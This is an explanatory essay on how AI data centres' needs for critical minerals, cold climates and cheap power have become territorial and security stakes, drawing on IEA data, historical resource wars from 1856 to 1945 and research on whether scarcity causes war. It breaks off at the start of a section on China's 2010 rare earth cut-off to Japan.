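# Critical minerals, cold climates and cheap power as territorial stakes of the AI buildout

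## What an AI data centre needs from mines, climate and power grids

A data centre is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. Firms that develop artificial intelligence (AI) fill theirs with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. These machines contain metals that only a few countries refine. They draw more electricity than many grids can spare, and nearly all of it turns into heat that must be removed. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an update of April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected that figure to rise by 75% in 2026.

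Governments now treat the minerals, power and sometimes the sites that AI data centres need as matters of national security, and some of the resulting disputes concern territory. It is much less clear whether AI causes these disputes, because carmakers, arms makers and electricity companies buy the same metals, and several of the disputes are older than the AI boom. The answer depends largely on which metals data centres use, how much power they need, and how large a share of world demand they account for.

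### The metals in the machines

A government calls a raw material a critical mineral when it judges the material essential to its economy or security and the supply easy to disrupt. AI hardware contains quite a few critical minerals, though fewer are in the AI chip than one might expect.

The most direct evidence comes from a chemical analysis of a GPU in *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers dismantled an Nvidia A100, a card that became standard equipment at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta after its release in 2020. They sorted the pieces by component, milled them, dissolved small samples in acid and measured which elements the solution contained. They found 32 elements weighing about 1.5 kg in total. Copper made up 1,374 g, followed by iron (45.5 g), tin (20.3 g), silicon (13.4 g) and nickel (11.1 g), and the card contained 0.04 g of gold.

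Roughly 1.3 kg of the copper is in the heat sink, a block of nearly pure metal that draws heat off the chip. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026), a modelling study, attributes almost all the depletion of metals to the heat sink and circuit board, and most of the carbon emissions to the processor and memory.

Falk and colleagues list no gallium, germanium, tantalum or rare earths, even though they designed one of their three acid treatments to bring out tantalum and gallium. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review, reports tantalum on the circuit boards of AI accelerators, along with gold, silver and palladium. Both could be right, because samples of 1.2 g can easily miss a trace metal found in only a few tiny components, and other cards may differ from the A100. An analysis of the finished card also does not detect materials used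 up in the chip factory, such as helium.

Even so, the amounts per card are small. Falk and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used up between 1,174 and 8,800 A100s, depending on how long a card lasts and how efficiently the software runs. The higher figure represents about 12 tonnes of copper. Their calculation assumes that one card works until it fails and another replaces it. Real training uses thousands of cards at once and then moves them to other work, but the method seems a fair measure of wear. They leave out networking, storage and cooling equipment, which they warn would add substantially to the total.

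The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of that equipment. Electricity arrives at high voltage and goes through transformers, which are made mainly of a special magnetic steel and copper or aluminium windings. Copper bars, switchgear and cables distribute it through the building. Converters then change its voltage and form several times before it reaches a chip. Their makers increasingly use gallium compounds, which waste less energy than silicon. The IMF (2025) says in its magazine that gallium and germanium are used in "advanced circuitry", which is true of the data centre as a whole but apparently not of the A100.

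Data moves between servers over copper for short distances and over glass fibre for longer ones. High-performance fibre needs germanium, and the lasers that send light through it use compounds of indium and gallium. Optical parts also use small amounts of rare earths, a family of seventeen chemically similar metals. Rare earths matter far more for the strong permanent magnets in a data centre's cooling fan motors and hard disk drives. Neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium are the rare earths used in such magnets.

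The rest of the cooling system consists of copper pipes and heat exchangers, with aluminium plates and heat sinks. Backup power comes from lithium-ion batteries, which contain lithium and graphite and, in some designs, nickel and cobalt. Operators now also use these batteries to smooth the power draw of AI servers, which can swing by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second. In its 2026 update, the IEA said data centres might hold 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030.

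All of this is approximate. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, notes that data on the materials in AI-specific data centres are scarce and that existing estimates describe ordinary rack servers.

### From ore to component

Rare-earth magnets are one example of how a mineral gets from the ground to a server. Miners dig the ore, crush it and concentrate the useful grains. A refinery dissolves the concentrate and separates the rare earths from one another. Separation is slow because the metals behave almost identically in solution, so the plant has to repeat the same chemical step hundreds of times. Other factories turn the resulting oxide into metal, the metal into alloy and the alloy into magnets, and a motor maker fits a magnet into a fan. Refining refers to the middle steps, which turn mined ore into pure metal or oxide and include separation.

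Mineral supply narrows sharply at the refining stage. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), the largest refining country for each of the main energy minerals held on average 70% of the market in 2025, up from 68% in 2020. Indonesia is the largest refiner of nickel, and China of most of the others. The IEA puts China's share above 90% for gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths.

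Mining is less geographically concentrated than refining, partly because mines must be where the ore is, and ore is found in many countries. Refineries can be built anywhere ships or trains reach, so companies build them where construction and operation cost least, and suppliers and trained staff gather nearby. Latin America and the Caribbean produce around 40% of the world's mined copper but refine only about a fifth of the key energy minerals they mine, excluding lithium. China built its lead in refining over decades, and competing with it is expensive. The IEA estimates that a refinery outside the dominant country costs from 20% to more than 150% more to build and, on average, about 50% more to run. Equipment is also an obstacle, as only one or two specialised suppliers outside China sell what is needed to refine gallium to very high purity.

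New projects, mainly plants in the United States and Malaysia, have slightly reduced China's dominance in rare earths. But planned mining outside China exceeds planned processing. The IEA calculates that by 2035 announced mines could produce nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earths, while planned refineries could handle under 40,000 tonnes and planned metal, alloy and magnet plants about 18,000 tonnes. Some of the ore would presumably have to go to China for processing.

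Some of the metals are produced almost entirely as by-products of others. Gallium occurs in traces in other ores, and producers recover it while making aluminium or zinc. Germanium comes from zinc and coal, and tellurium from copper and lead. Their output follows the market for the main metal. If the price of gallium tripled, an aluminium company would still have no reason to mine more bauxite, because it earns almost nothing from gallium compared with aluminium. It might install equipment to recover gallium it used to discard, but this takes time and hard-to-find machinery. Once the company recovers all the gallium in its processing stream, a higher price cannot increase its output further.

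Many by-products come from copper, zinc and lead smelters, whose processing fees have collapsed. The IEA reports that miners and copper smelters settled on a benchmark fee of zero dollars a tonne for 2026, the lowest ever. Smelters outside China ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2025, compared with around 85% in China. If more struggling smelters close, a country could lose a source of chip metals because of a slump in the copper business that has nothing to do with AI.

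### How much of the demand comes from AI

In *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimates what data-centre construction will need in 2030 as a share of world demand in 2024.

| Metal | Data centres' demand in 2030, as a share of all demand in 2024 | Top three countries' share of refining, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | up to 11% | over 90% |
| Rare earths | over 3% | over 90% (magnet metals) |
| Silicon | up to 2% | over 90% |
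| Copper | up to 2% | nearly 60% |

The IEA's website gives a slightly different figure for gallium, up to 10% of current supply, and puts China's share of gallium refining at 95%. The demand percentages cover all data centres, so AI's share can be no larger. They also compare demand in 2030 with the market in an earlier year. If total demand for a metal grows before 2030, data centres' actual share that year will be lower.

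The electricity forecast in the IEA's 2026 update is close to the 2025 one. This suggests that the mineral estimates, which assume the same expansion, still roughly hold. Gallium, which is used in power electronics, could be the exception. New AI data centres are moving to high-voltage direct current, and the power drawn by a single server rack is due to rise fourfold between 2025 and 2027, after rising elevenfold in the previous five years. Both changes require more and better power electronics.

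The metal that AI strains most is one that the world uses in tiny amounts. AI strains copper less because the world uses so much of it. Data centres would take 512,000 tonnes of copper in 2030, but the IEA expects yearly demand to grow by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, with electricity networks as a main cause. Announced projects leave a supply gap of about 25% in 2035, so a copper shortage looks likely, and it would look likely even without AI.

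Data centres also share metals with cars and wind turbines. Electric vehicles, batteries, grids, wind and solar power together produced about 75% of the growth in demand for the main energy minerals in 2025, up from 70% the year before, according to the IEA's 2026 outlook. The magnet metals in server fans are also used in electric car motors, and a car needs far more of them than a fan does. The solar industry is another large buyer of chip materials, because solar panels often need the same specialised inputs, as the IEA pointed out in 2025.

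Arms are the hardest use to assess because governments publish little about what goes into them. The IEA associates aerospace and defence chiefly with cobalt, titanium, tungsten and yttrium, and semiconductors, robotics and AI with gallium, germanium, indium and antimony. In practice the two groups overlap more than these lists suggest, since gallium, germanium and the magnet metals all have military uses. Defence ministries worried about their missile supplies will try to secure these metals whether or not anyone is building data centres.

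The danger for buyers of AI servers is an interruption in mineral supply, more than high prices. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would add 0.1% to the car's cost. A rack of AI servers costs far more than a car, so its buyers could probably absorb higher metal prices at least as easily. Governments can cut off supply with export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad or ban the sale altogether. Such controls have already raised the price of gallium in Europe to around five times its price in China.

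The remedies look cheap by comparison. Building magnet supply chains outside the dominant producer would cost around $60 billion over ten years, according to IEA figures. That is less than a tenth of what the biggest technology companies expected to invest in 2026 alone. Stockpiling eleven high-risk materials would cost countries outside the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year. At those costs, it is difficult to make a case for taking territory. The shortage is mostly one of plants, machinery and skilled people, and capturing an ore deposit would provide none of these. But a refinery outside China still needs ore, and a government planning for the 2040s may care about deposits that no company would develop today.

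### Electricity and heat

A gigawatt (GW), or a thousand megawatts, measures how fast a site draws electricity. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures how much it uses over a period. A campus that draws 1 GW through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. Iceland uses roughly 20 TWh a year, most of it in aluminium smelters, so the campus would use a little over two-fifths as much as the whole country. Actual use would be somewhat lower, because operators often request bigger grid connections than they need at first and install servers gradually.

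The IEA's April 2026 update put the electricity consumption of the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, as much as 55 of these campuses running at full power all year. Consumption rose 17% from the year before, and 50% in data centres built for AI. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres took about 1.7%. The IEA's central forecast for 2030 is 950 TWh, around 3% of global demand, with consumption by AI-focused data centres tripling.

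That is a modest share, but it causes trouble because the load is unevenly spread. In *Energy and AI*, the IEA expected the capacity of American data centres to rise from 6% of the country's peak electricity demand to 13% by 2030, and some regions carry much more than the national average. New power lines take years to build, and the wait for a transformer nearly doubled in two to three years. Would-be customers join a grid connection queue, the list of projects waiting for the grid operator to let them draw or supply power. The IEA estimates that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

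Climate affects how much electricity a data centre needs for cooling. When the air outside is colder than the fluid coming off the servers, fans and pumps are enough to remove the heat. When it is warmer, the site has to run compressors, as a refrigerator does, which use a lot of electricity. Engineers measure this extra electricity use with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computers use. A value of 1.0 would mean that cooling and other overhead used no electricity.

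A data centre with a 1 GW grid connection can supply 0.8 GW to its computers at a PUE of 1.25 and 0.91 GW at a PUE of 1.1, enough for about 14% more computing. A cold climate makes the lower PUE easier to reach. Where electricity is plentiful, this only reduces the bill, but where grid connections are scarce, it provides capacity that the operator could not otherwise buy that year. Good cooling design can also lower the PUE in a warm place, and cold air cannot make up for a grid with no spare power.

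### Four kinds of stake

Disputes over critical minerals, cold climates and cheap power differ greatly in their consequences, though press coverage tends to call them all "resource wars". A sovereignty claim is a demand that territory change hands, as when US President Donald Trump proposed in 2019 to buy Greenland from Denmark. A control right is a legal power over another country's land or assets without ownership, such as the US right to run a military base in Greenland under a 1951 treaty with Denmark. An access deal is an agreement to buy, finance or get priority access to another country's minerals, land or power. A deal of April 2025, for example, gave the United States a share in an investment fund financed by new Ukrainian mineral licences. An allocation dispute is a conflict inside one country over who gets scarce power, land or water. The moratoriums that several authorities have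 placed on new data centres while they work through their connection queues are an example.

These categories can overlap. A lender who finances a mine may ask for a veto over later investors, which would turn an access deal into a control right. The need for a local presence also differs between metals and electricity. A buyer can ship gallium or magnets across an ocean without owning the place they came from. Electricity is hard to transmit over long distances, so a company that wants a country's cheap power usually has to put its data centre there, on that country's land and under its laws.

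## Wars and seizures over raw materials, 1856–1945, and what research says about them

Governments have sometimes taken land, or sent troops to it, to secure a raw material. Five episodes from 1856 to 1945 help show why they did so and whether they gained from it.

### From guano to oil

In the 1850s American farmers wanted guano, dried seabird droppings that make a strong fertiliser. Peru owned the best deposits and sold them through a monopoly at prices the farmers resented. Congress responded with the Guano Islands Act of 1856, which let a US citizen who found guano on an island take possession of it if no other government held the island and no other country's citizens occupied it. The president could then treat the island as belonging to the United States and use the navy to protect the finder's rights. Under the act, the United States could give up an island once the guano was gone.

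Americans claimed around a hundred islands in the Caribbean and the Pacific under the Guano Islands Act of 1856. These claims to sovereignty met little resistance because almost nobody lived on the islands. A few islands made money for the companies that mined them, but many others had little guano, or guano that had lost its nitrogen to rain. The United States still owns several of the islands, though guano mining there has ended, and Haiti still disputes the US claim to one of them, Navassa.

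Nitrate, a mineral salt used in fertiliser and explosives, led to a much larger fight. The deposits lay in the Atacama Desert, in Peru and on what was then Bolivia's coast, where Chilean companies did much of the mining. Bolivia had promised by treaty not to raise taxes on them. In 1878 it imposed a new export tax, and when it moved to auction off a company that refused to pay, Chile landed troops. Peru had a secret alliance with Bolivia and was soon at war too. By 1884 Chile had taken Bolivia's whole coastline and Peru's nitrate province of Tarapacá.

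Chile gained financially from the War of the Pacific. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) reports that nitrate income rose to 48% of the Chilean government's revenue and stayed near that level until the First World War. National revenue rose from 15 million pesos in 1880 to 60 million in 1890. The conditions were unusually good for a conqueror because the desert held the world's only commercially viable deposits of sodium nitrate, few people lived there, and Chile could collect its gains through an export tax while private companies, many of them British, ran the works. The boom faded after German chemists learned to make nitrogen compounds from air, shortly before the First World War. Bolivia still seeks the return of the coast it lost in the War of the Pacific.

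The Allies and Germany fought over Narvik in 1940 because the Norwegian port, whose surroundings now attract AI data centres, shipped Swedish iron ore that German steelmakers depended on. The ore came by rail from northern Sweden because the Swedish port of Luleå freezes in winter and Narvik does not. Britain laid mines in Norwegian waters on 8 April 1940 to stop the ore ships, and German forces, already at sea, landed in Norway the next day. Germany lost ten destroyers in two naval battles at Narvik. Allied troops captured the town on 28 May, wrecked the port and left within two weeks because France was collapsing.

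Ore only partly explains the invasion, because Germany also wanted naval bases on the Norwegian coast. It is doubtful that the invasion was worthwhile. Less ore went through Narvik than before the war, and Germany kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers in Norway until 1945. Sweden also sold Germany ore through its Baltic ports throughout the war, so Germany had fought for only one of the ore routes.

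The same campaign overran Denmark and cut off Greenland, then a Danish colony. The United States needed aluminium for aircraft, and smelters dissolve aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, which lets them work at about 1,000°C instead of more than 2,000°C. The only large natural deposit of cryolite was at Ivittuut in south-west Greenland. In 1940 the United States supplied guns for the mine and arranged for former members of its Coast Guard to guard it. In April 1941 the Danish envoy in Washington, Henrik Kauffmann, signed an agreement that recognised Danish sovereignty over Greenland and let the United States build bases there. The government in occupied Copenhagen had not authorised him to sign, and it disowned him.

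American troops later took over guard duty, the cryolite went to North American smelters, and the proceeds bought supplies that Denmark could no longer send. The United States obtained a control right and an access deal without claiming the territory, a large difference from the present Greenland dispute. This was probably the best bargain of the five cases, since the local authorities were willing to sell and conquest was unnecessary.

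Japan was in the opposite position in 1941, because its suppliers had stopped selling it oil. By the late 1930s it produced only 7% of the oil it used, according to Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 16 Overview*, and bought 80% from the United States and 10% from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. It had been at war in China since 1937. When its troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States, Britain and the Dutch East Indies froze Japanese assets. The freeze stopped all oil sales to Japan, though President Roosevelt may not have intended that.

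With its oil reserves running down, Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 to protect the flank of its advance on the Dutch East Indies. Within a few months it had captured the oil fields there, and its engineers got many of the damaged wells working again. But American submarines attacked the tankers carrying the oil home, and by 1945 almost no oil was reaching Japan.

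### Does scarcity lead to war?

Michael Klare, an American defence analyst, is most closely associated with the argument that such wars will return, which he made in *Resource Wars* (2001), a talk about his book of the same name. He pointed to three pressures on resources, finding explanations of post-Cold War conflict that relied on ethnic hatred or clashing civilisations unsatisfactory. World population had grown from about 1.5 billion to 6 billion in a century, consumption per person had risen even faster, and industry was spreading to Asia and Latin America. Earlier powers short of materials could expand into regions that others had barely exploited, and Klare thought few such regions remained.

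Klare expected prices, new technology and cooperation to relieve much of the pressure from scarcity, so the common summary of his view, "scarcity breeds war", is too simple. He worried most about governments' belief that certain materials are vital to national security and therefore worth fighting for. His main example was the Carter Doctrine of 1980, under which the United States would use military force if necessary to keep oil flowing from the Persian Gulf. On this account, a shortage becomes dangerous when officials treat it as a matter of defence rather than trade. Governments have since come to treat critical minerals this way, though that does not show that war follows.

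Emily Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, examined 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territory that contained oil or gas or was believed to. They ranged from brief border violations to the two world wars. She found no classic oil wars, which she defines as severe conflicts that a country starts in order to get oil. About 20 were "oil spats", brief and mostly bloodless clashes, usually between countries that were already hostile. None of these spats grew into a larger war.

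The harder cases are the wars in which oil clearly mattered. Meierding classes Japan's attack on the Dutch East Indies as an "oil campaign", an attempt to seize oil during a war that had begun for other reasons. She argues that Japan would not have attacked the islands if it had not been at war in China. The only case she classes as an "oil gambit" is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. She concludes from Iraqi records captured in 2003 that Saddam Hussein believed the United States was using low oil prices to bring him down and saw conquest as his only way to survive.

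She argues that oil wars are rare because they are not worth fighting. An invader has to win, may wreck the wells in the process, and then has to occupy land where people resent it. Other countries may respond with sanctions or force, and the foreign companies that finance and run oil production tend to stay away from conquered territory. Buying oil avoids all these problems.

*Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion of Meierding's book *The Oil Wars Myth*, notes that states fought for gold, spices, salt and iron in earlier centuries. But by 1912, when oil had become valuable enough to fight over, nationalism had made occupation harder and norms against conquest were beginning to form. Oil also needs expensive equipment that is easy to damage. Chile faced few of these obstacles in 1879, so its success with nitrate is a poor guide to what a conqueror could expect now. Modern mineral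 refining looks more like the oil industry in this respect.

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Walker (2024), in *Oil Empire and Japan's Southern Advance*, treats the fighting in the South Pacific as a resource war because Japan was trying to gain energy independence by taking the Dutch oil fields. Meierding accepts that motive but doesn't classify the episode as a classic oil war, a term she defines strictly. Her distinction matters for predicting wars. If she is right, a shortage on its own rarely makes a peaceful country attack, but it can make a country already at war attack someone new.

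A more serious doubt is whether oil wars are rare because they are unprofitable or because deterrence prevents them. The United States has stationed forces in the Gulf for decades, partly to deter conquest. Meierding thinks there was little to deter, and that the American presence worsened the situation in 1990 by adding to Saddam's fears. But her count of conflicts cannot settle the question, because it leaves out any wars that deterrence prevented. She also warns that belief in resource wars could be self-fulfilling. Governments that expect others to seize resources may restrict trade and hoard supplies, which leaves other countries with fewer peaceful ways to get what they need.

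Events in 2026 have tested one of Meierding's obstacles to conquest, foreign disapproval. On 3 January US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Trump administration then said it would control Venezuela's oil sales indefinitely (Hill, Iversen and Hart, 2026, *Oil, Power, and the Climate Stakes of the U.S. Move in Venezuela*). Klare (2026) connected the raid with Donald Trump's old complaint that the United States should have taken Iraq's oil. The administration annexed nothing, and controlling oil sales costs far less than occupying a country, so Meierding's reasons why conquest fails apply only in part.

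### Governments that start wars with oil money

In *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (2010), Jeff Colgan compared petrostates with other states from 1945 to 2001, defining a petrostate as one whose net oil exports make up at least 10% of its economy. Petrostates were attacked at a 30% higher rate than other states, but they started militarised disputes at a 94% higher rate. If countries fought mainly to capture oil, we would expect petrostates to be chiefly targets rather than initiators.

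Colgan traced most of the difference to petrostates with revolutionary governments, such as Iran after 1979 or Libya under Muammar Gaddafi. Revolutionary leaders tend to tolerate risk, and they have usually removed the institutions that could restrain them. Oil revenue lets them buy weapons and political support even if a war goes badly. States that combined oil with a revolutionary government were more than three times as likely to start a dispute as other states. Oil without such a government made little difference, because it also gives a ruler good reasons to keep trade running. Kuwait had as much oil as Libya and a similar population, but was far more peaceful.

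The finding may depend heavily on one war. In *Oil and War*, an exchange between Colgan and his critics, the effect of being a revolutionary petrostate is no longer statistically significant once the critics control separately for the 18 country-years of the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88. This does not prove Colgan wrong, because removing the biggest example weakens the evidence for almost any theory. But his threefold figure is not a safe basis for predicting what other states will do. It is even less safe for minerals, since few governments earn nearly as much from gallium or rare earths as Gulf rulers earn from oil.

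### Why a shrinking stock can make war more tempting

Economists have tried to work out when fighting for a resource would be rational. A 2012 model by Acemoglu and colleagues has two countries, one that owns a limited stock of a resource and one that buys it. Each year the buyer may also build an army and invade. The invasion captures a share of what is left in the ground and destroys the rest. The more heavily the buyer has armed, the larger the share it captures.

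The result depends mainly on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Demand is inelastic when this number is below 1, as it is for oil. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the quantity on sale quadruples the price in the model, so buyers spend twice as much in total. With an elasticity of 2, the same halving raises the price by only about 41%, and total spending falls by about 29%.

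Now take the simplest version, in which a large enough army captures the whole stock. The buyer would use the resource at the same rate whether it owned it or imported it. The only gain from war is therefore the import bill it no longer has to pay. In symbols:

gain from war = K × e^(1 − 1/σ) − l

Here e is the remaining stock, σ is the elasticity, l is the cost of the army, and K is a constant that depends on σ and on how much people value the future. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the bill that a war would cancel doubles each time the stock halves. The cost of the army stays the same, so the bill eventually exceeds it, however expensive the army is. When σ is above 1, the bill shrinks as the stock does, and a buyer that prefers peace today will prefer it even more strongly later.

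Companies in the country that owns the resource can bring the war forward. A company that expects an invasion in ten years will sell as much as it can before then, since it will lose whatever remains. Faster sales run down the stock, which makes the buyer want to invade sooner. The companies then have reason to sell even faster. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace". In their model, with inelastic demand and an invader able to capture a large enough share, war breaks out immediately if nothing limits the speed of extraction. If there is a limit, the companies produce at full capacity until the war comes. No single company can prevent this by holding back, because its sales are too small to matter.

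A government that controls its country's exports can slow extraction and offer the buyer terms good enough to keep the peace. But it cannot promise to keep those terms for ever, so the buyer maintains an army as leverage, and the owner in effect pays for that army through lower prices. If the army is expensive enough, the buyer may prefer one war to decades of armed bargaining. State control can therefore prevent a war that would have happened under a free market, but it can also cause a new one.

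Acemoglu and colleagues use the War of the Pacific to illustrate their theory. British farmers kept buying nitrate when its price rose, and Chile and Bolivia had tried, with little success, to manage the industry jointly under agreements of 1866 and 1872. But the war only partly fits the theory, because the nitrate fields were far from exhausted in 1879. They had become more valuable, and Chile and Bolivia disagreed over the tax.

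The metals in AI hardware fit the model in one respect. Demand for gallium and magnet metals is probably inelastic, because they add so little to the cost of a car or server. But the bottleneck is in refining, and an invader that damaged the plants and drove off the staff would capture very little of the supply. In the model, a buyer that can capture only a small share stays at peace even when demand is inelastic.

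### Oil close to a border

In *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (working paper 2013, journal version 2015), Caselli, Morelli and Rohner asked instead whether it matters where the resource is. In their model, two countries sit side by side on a line, separated by a border. A war moves the border to an unpredictable new position, and an oil field belongs to whichever country's territory then contains it. A field 20 km inside a neighbour's territory is much easier to reach than one 800 km away.

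An oil discovery near a border makes the country that owns the oil more cautious, because it now has something to lose, and makes its neighbour more tempted to attack. The overall risk of war rises because most countries have strong reasons not to fight in most years. The owner was already unlikely to attack, so its extra caution prevents few wars, while the extra temptation can lead the neighbour to attack. In an invented example, suppose each country had a 2.3% chance of wanting war in a given year. If motives other than oil vary along a bell curve, the discovery might cut the owner's chance to 0.6% and raise the neighbour's to 6.7%.

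To test this, Caselli and colleagues studied 606 pairs of countries that share a border or lie within 400 miles of each other across water. They combined maps of borders since 1946 with the locations of known oil and gas fields, and counted a pair as hostile in any year when one country used military force against the other. They accounted for trade, wealth, military strength and type of government, and for the possibility that some countries are more warlike than others. In effect, they compared how the same country got on with different neighbours.

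| Oil in the pair of countries | Estimated chance of hostility in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has oil | 3.1% |
| One has oil, right at the border | 11.6% |
| Both have oil, one at the border and the other far away | 8.6% |
| Both have oil, at equal middling distances | 4.1% |
| Average of all pairs | 5.7% |

When only one of two countries had oil and it was far from their border, the risk of conflict was about the same as when neither had oil. Paying for weapons is therefore unlikely to be the only way oil leads to conflict, since oil money buys as many weapons wherever the well is. The pattern also held for fields discovered after the border was fixed, so it is not simply a result of countries drawing their borders around oil.

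Caselli and colleagues had too few discoveries and border changes to reliably compare the same pair of countries before and after them, and when they tried, most of the results lost statistical significance. Their measure of hostility also covers anything from a seized ship to a full war, and the border moved in only 7.4% of hostile years. Many of these incidents could be the harmless spats Meierding describes. But when Caselli and colleagues counted only full-scale wars, oil near the border still raised the risk, which is harder to reconcile with her view that oil never causes major conflicts. She would reply that a war in an oil region need not be a war for oil. The comparison of distances weakens that reply, though it cannot show any particular government's motives.

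Caselli and colleagues also disagree with Colgan, finding that countries with oil are less likely to be the attacker, especially when the oil is near the border. They suggest the difference may come from their sample, which includes only neighbours, or from their fuller set of controls. Both findings could hold if most oil states guard what they have and a few revolutionary governments spend their oil revenue on wars. For minerals, the finding about distance applies to mines in a disputed border region, but has little bearing on a deposit an ocean away or on a refinery.

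### When seizure pays

These arguments can be combined into a simple test. Seizing a resource pays only if

p × V − (F + H + P) > B

where p is the chance of success and V is what the resource is worth to the country that wants it. F is the cost of fighting, H the cost of holding the territory and P the cost of punishment, such as sanctions or lost investment. B is what the country would gain by buying instead, which is the value of the resource minus the price.

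Suppose a deposit could supply metal worth $40 billion to a country's industries over twenty years, and the country could buy that metal for $10 billion, a net gain of $30 billion. If seizing the deposit had an 80% chance of success, its expected value would be $32 billion before costs. Subtracting $5 billion for fighting, $10 billion for garrisons and $8 billion for sanctions leaves $9 billion. Buying is therefore better unless the price of the metal more than triples, to over $31 billion.

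If an embargo means nobody will sell at any price, B falls to zero and a $9 billion gain from war looks attractive. Japan's leaders faced something like this choice in 1941, and they underestimated P, which turned out to be a war with the United States. But buying is rarely the only alternative to war. If the country could develop its own mine and refinery in time for $25 billion, it would gain $15 billion and again have no reason to fight. The danger of an embargo therefore depends largely on how long that would take.

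*Crude Calculations* (2021) links the decline of conquest to economic productivity, which helps explain why H is now so high for rich countries. Productivity affects conquest in both directions, but one effect is that a more productive country gives up more when it uses people and money for conquest instead of at home. A rich country that garrisons 10,000 people loses the work they would otherwise have done, and it must also pay them.

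The test assumes that a country acts as a single decision-maker that carefully weighs gains and losses, but countries don't act that way. Under the Guano Islands Act, companies kept the profits while taxpayers paid for the navy. Leaders may also overestimate p, or want a war for reasons of pride or political survival. Sometimes a country's aim is to keep a resource from an enemy, as Britain's was off Norway, in which case V should include the damage to the enemy.

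For critical minerals, V also depends on how much of the ore the conqueror can get refined. Suppose the country in the example can refine only half the deposit's output and no one else will process the rest. V drops to $20 billion and the expected value of seizure to $16 billion. Seizure costs $23 billion, so the country would expect to lose $7 billion by seizing the deposit, even under a total embargo.

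## How rare earth refining moved to China, and the cut-off of Japan in 2010

China came to dominate rare earth refining without taking territory. From the late 1980s its producers undersold the Californian mine that had supplied most of the world, and the mine closed in 2002. In 2010 Chinese officials apparently used this dominance to cut off rare earth supplies to Japan during a dispute over islands. Much of the later argument about mineral security draws on that episode, although researchers still disagree about what happened.

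### From California to Inner Mongolia

Geologists looking for uranium found the Mountain Pass deposit in the Mojave Desert after the Second World War. The Molybdenum Corporation of America, later called Molycorp, bought the claim. Production jumped in 1965, when television makers began using the rare earth europium to get a brighter red. According to the Science History Institute's *Producers Case Study*, Molycorp dominated world rare earth production and exports from about 1960 until the 1990s.

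The ore contains some radioactive thorium, and the pipeline that carried the plant's waste to evaporation ponds in the desert kept bursting. Science News Explores' *Rare-earth mining is dirty but key to a climate-friendlier future* reports some 60 spills, which released about 2,000 tonnes of waste. The owner had to clean up and pay fines in 1997, and closed the separation plant in 1998 and the mine in 2002.

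China's largest deposit, Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia, holds rare earths in the same rock as iron ore, so iron sales help pay for the mining. Southern China also has clays rich in the scarcer heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium. Miners can wash these out with ammonium sulphate in small, cheap operations that badly damage the land. From 1985 the government refunded value-added tax on rare earth exports (Wang, Cook and Teixeira, *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*), and around 1990 it declared the metals strategic.

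In 1994 American and Chinese output differed by only 10,000 tonnes. Less than ten years later the United States produced almost nothing and China more than 80,000 tonnes, according to Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*. She attributes this mainly to lower production costs and weak environmental rules in China, and partly to state investment. Global Trade Alert (2023), a group that monitors trade policy, argues that American regulation also contributed. The two accounts are compatible, since Chinese mines polluted heavily and paid little for it, while Mountain Pass had to pay for its spills when prices were too low to cover the cost.

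### Separating metals that behave almost alike

When the separation plant closed, the United States also began to lose the people who knew how to run one. The usual method, solvent extraction, separates rare earths using tiny differences in how strongly each one binds to certain organic acids.

The plant first dissolves the ore concentrate in acid, which gives a watery solution of all the rare earths. Workers stir this solution with kerosene that contains one of the organic acids. The organic acid pulls metal out of the water and into the kerosene, and binds the heavier rare earths a little more readily than the lighter ones. When the stirring stops, the kerosene floats to the top, carrying slightly more of the heavier metals.

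One round separates the metals only slightly, so the plant runs a long row of tanks with kerosene and water flowing in opposite directions. As they flow, the kerosene grows richer in the heavier metal and the water richer in the lighter one. Along the way, a weak acid wash pushes stray lighter metal back into the water. At the end, a stronger acid strips the heavier metal from the kerosene, which the plant then reuses. Workers turn the metal into a solid salt and bake it into oxide.

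The row is so long because each stage separates similar metals only slightly. The separation factor of two metals is their ratio in the kerosene divided by their ratio in the water. For neodymium and praseodymium it is only about 1.5 with common extractants. Starting from equal amounts, *n* perfect stages give a ratio of 1.5 to the power *n*. Neodymium of 99.9% purity needs a ratio of about 1,000 to 1, and therefore at least 17 stages, with another 17 to purify the praseodymium. This minimum assumes that the plant takes out no product while it runs. A working plant needs many more stages, and it has to separate the other rare earths as well, so the total can reach the hundreds.

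Such a plant is hard to run because a small change in acidity or flow in one tank shifts the balance in all the others, and the row may then need weeks to settle. In the 1970s the Chinese chemist Xu Guangxian worked out how to calculate the flows and the number of stages in advance, which spared Chinese plants much trial and error.

### The autumn of 2010

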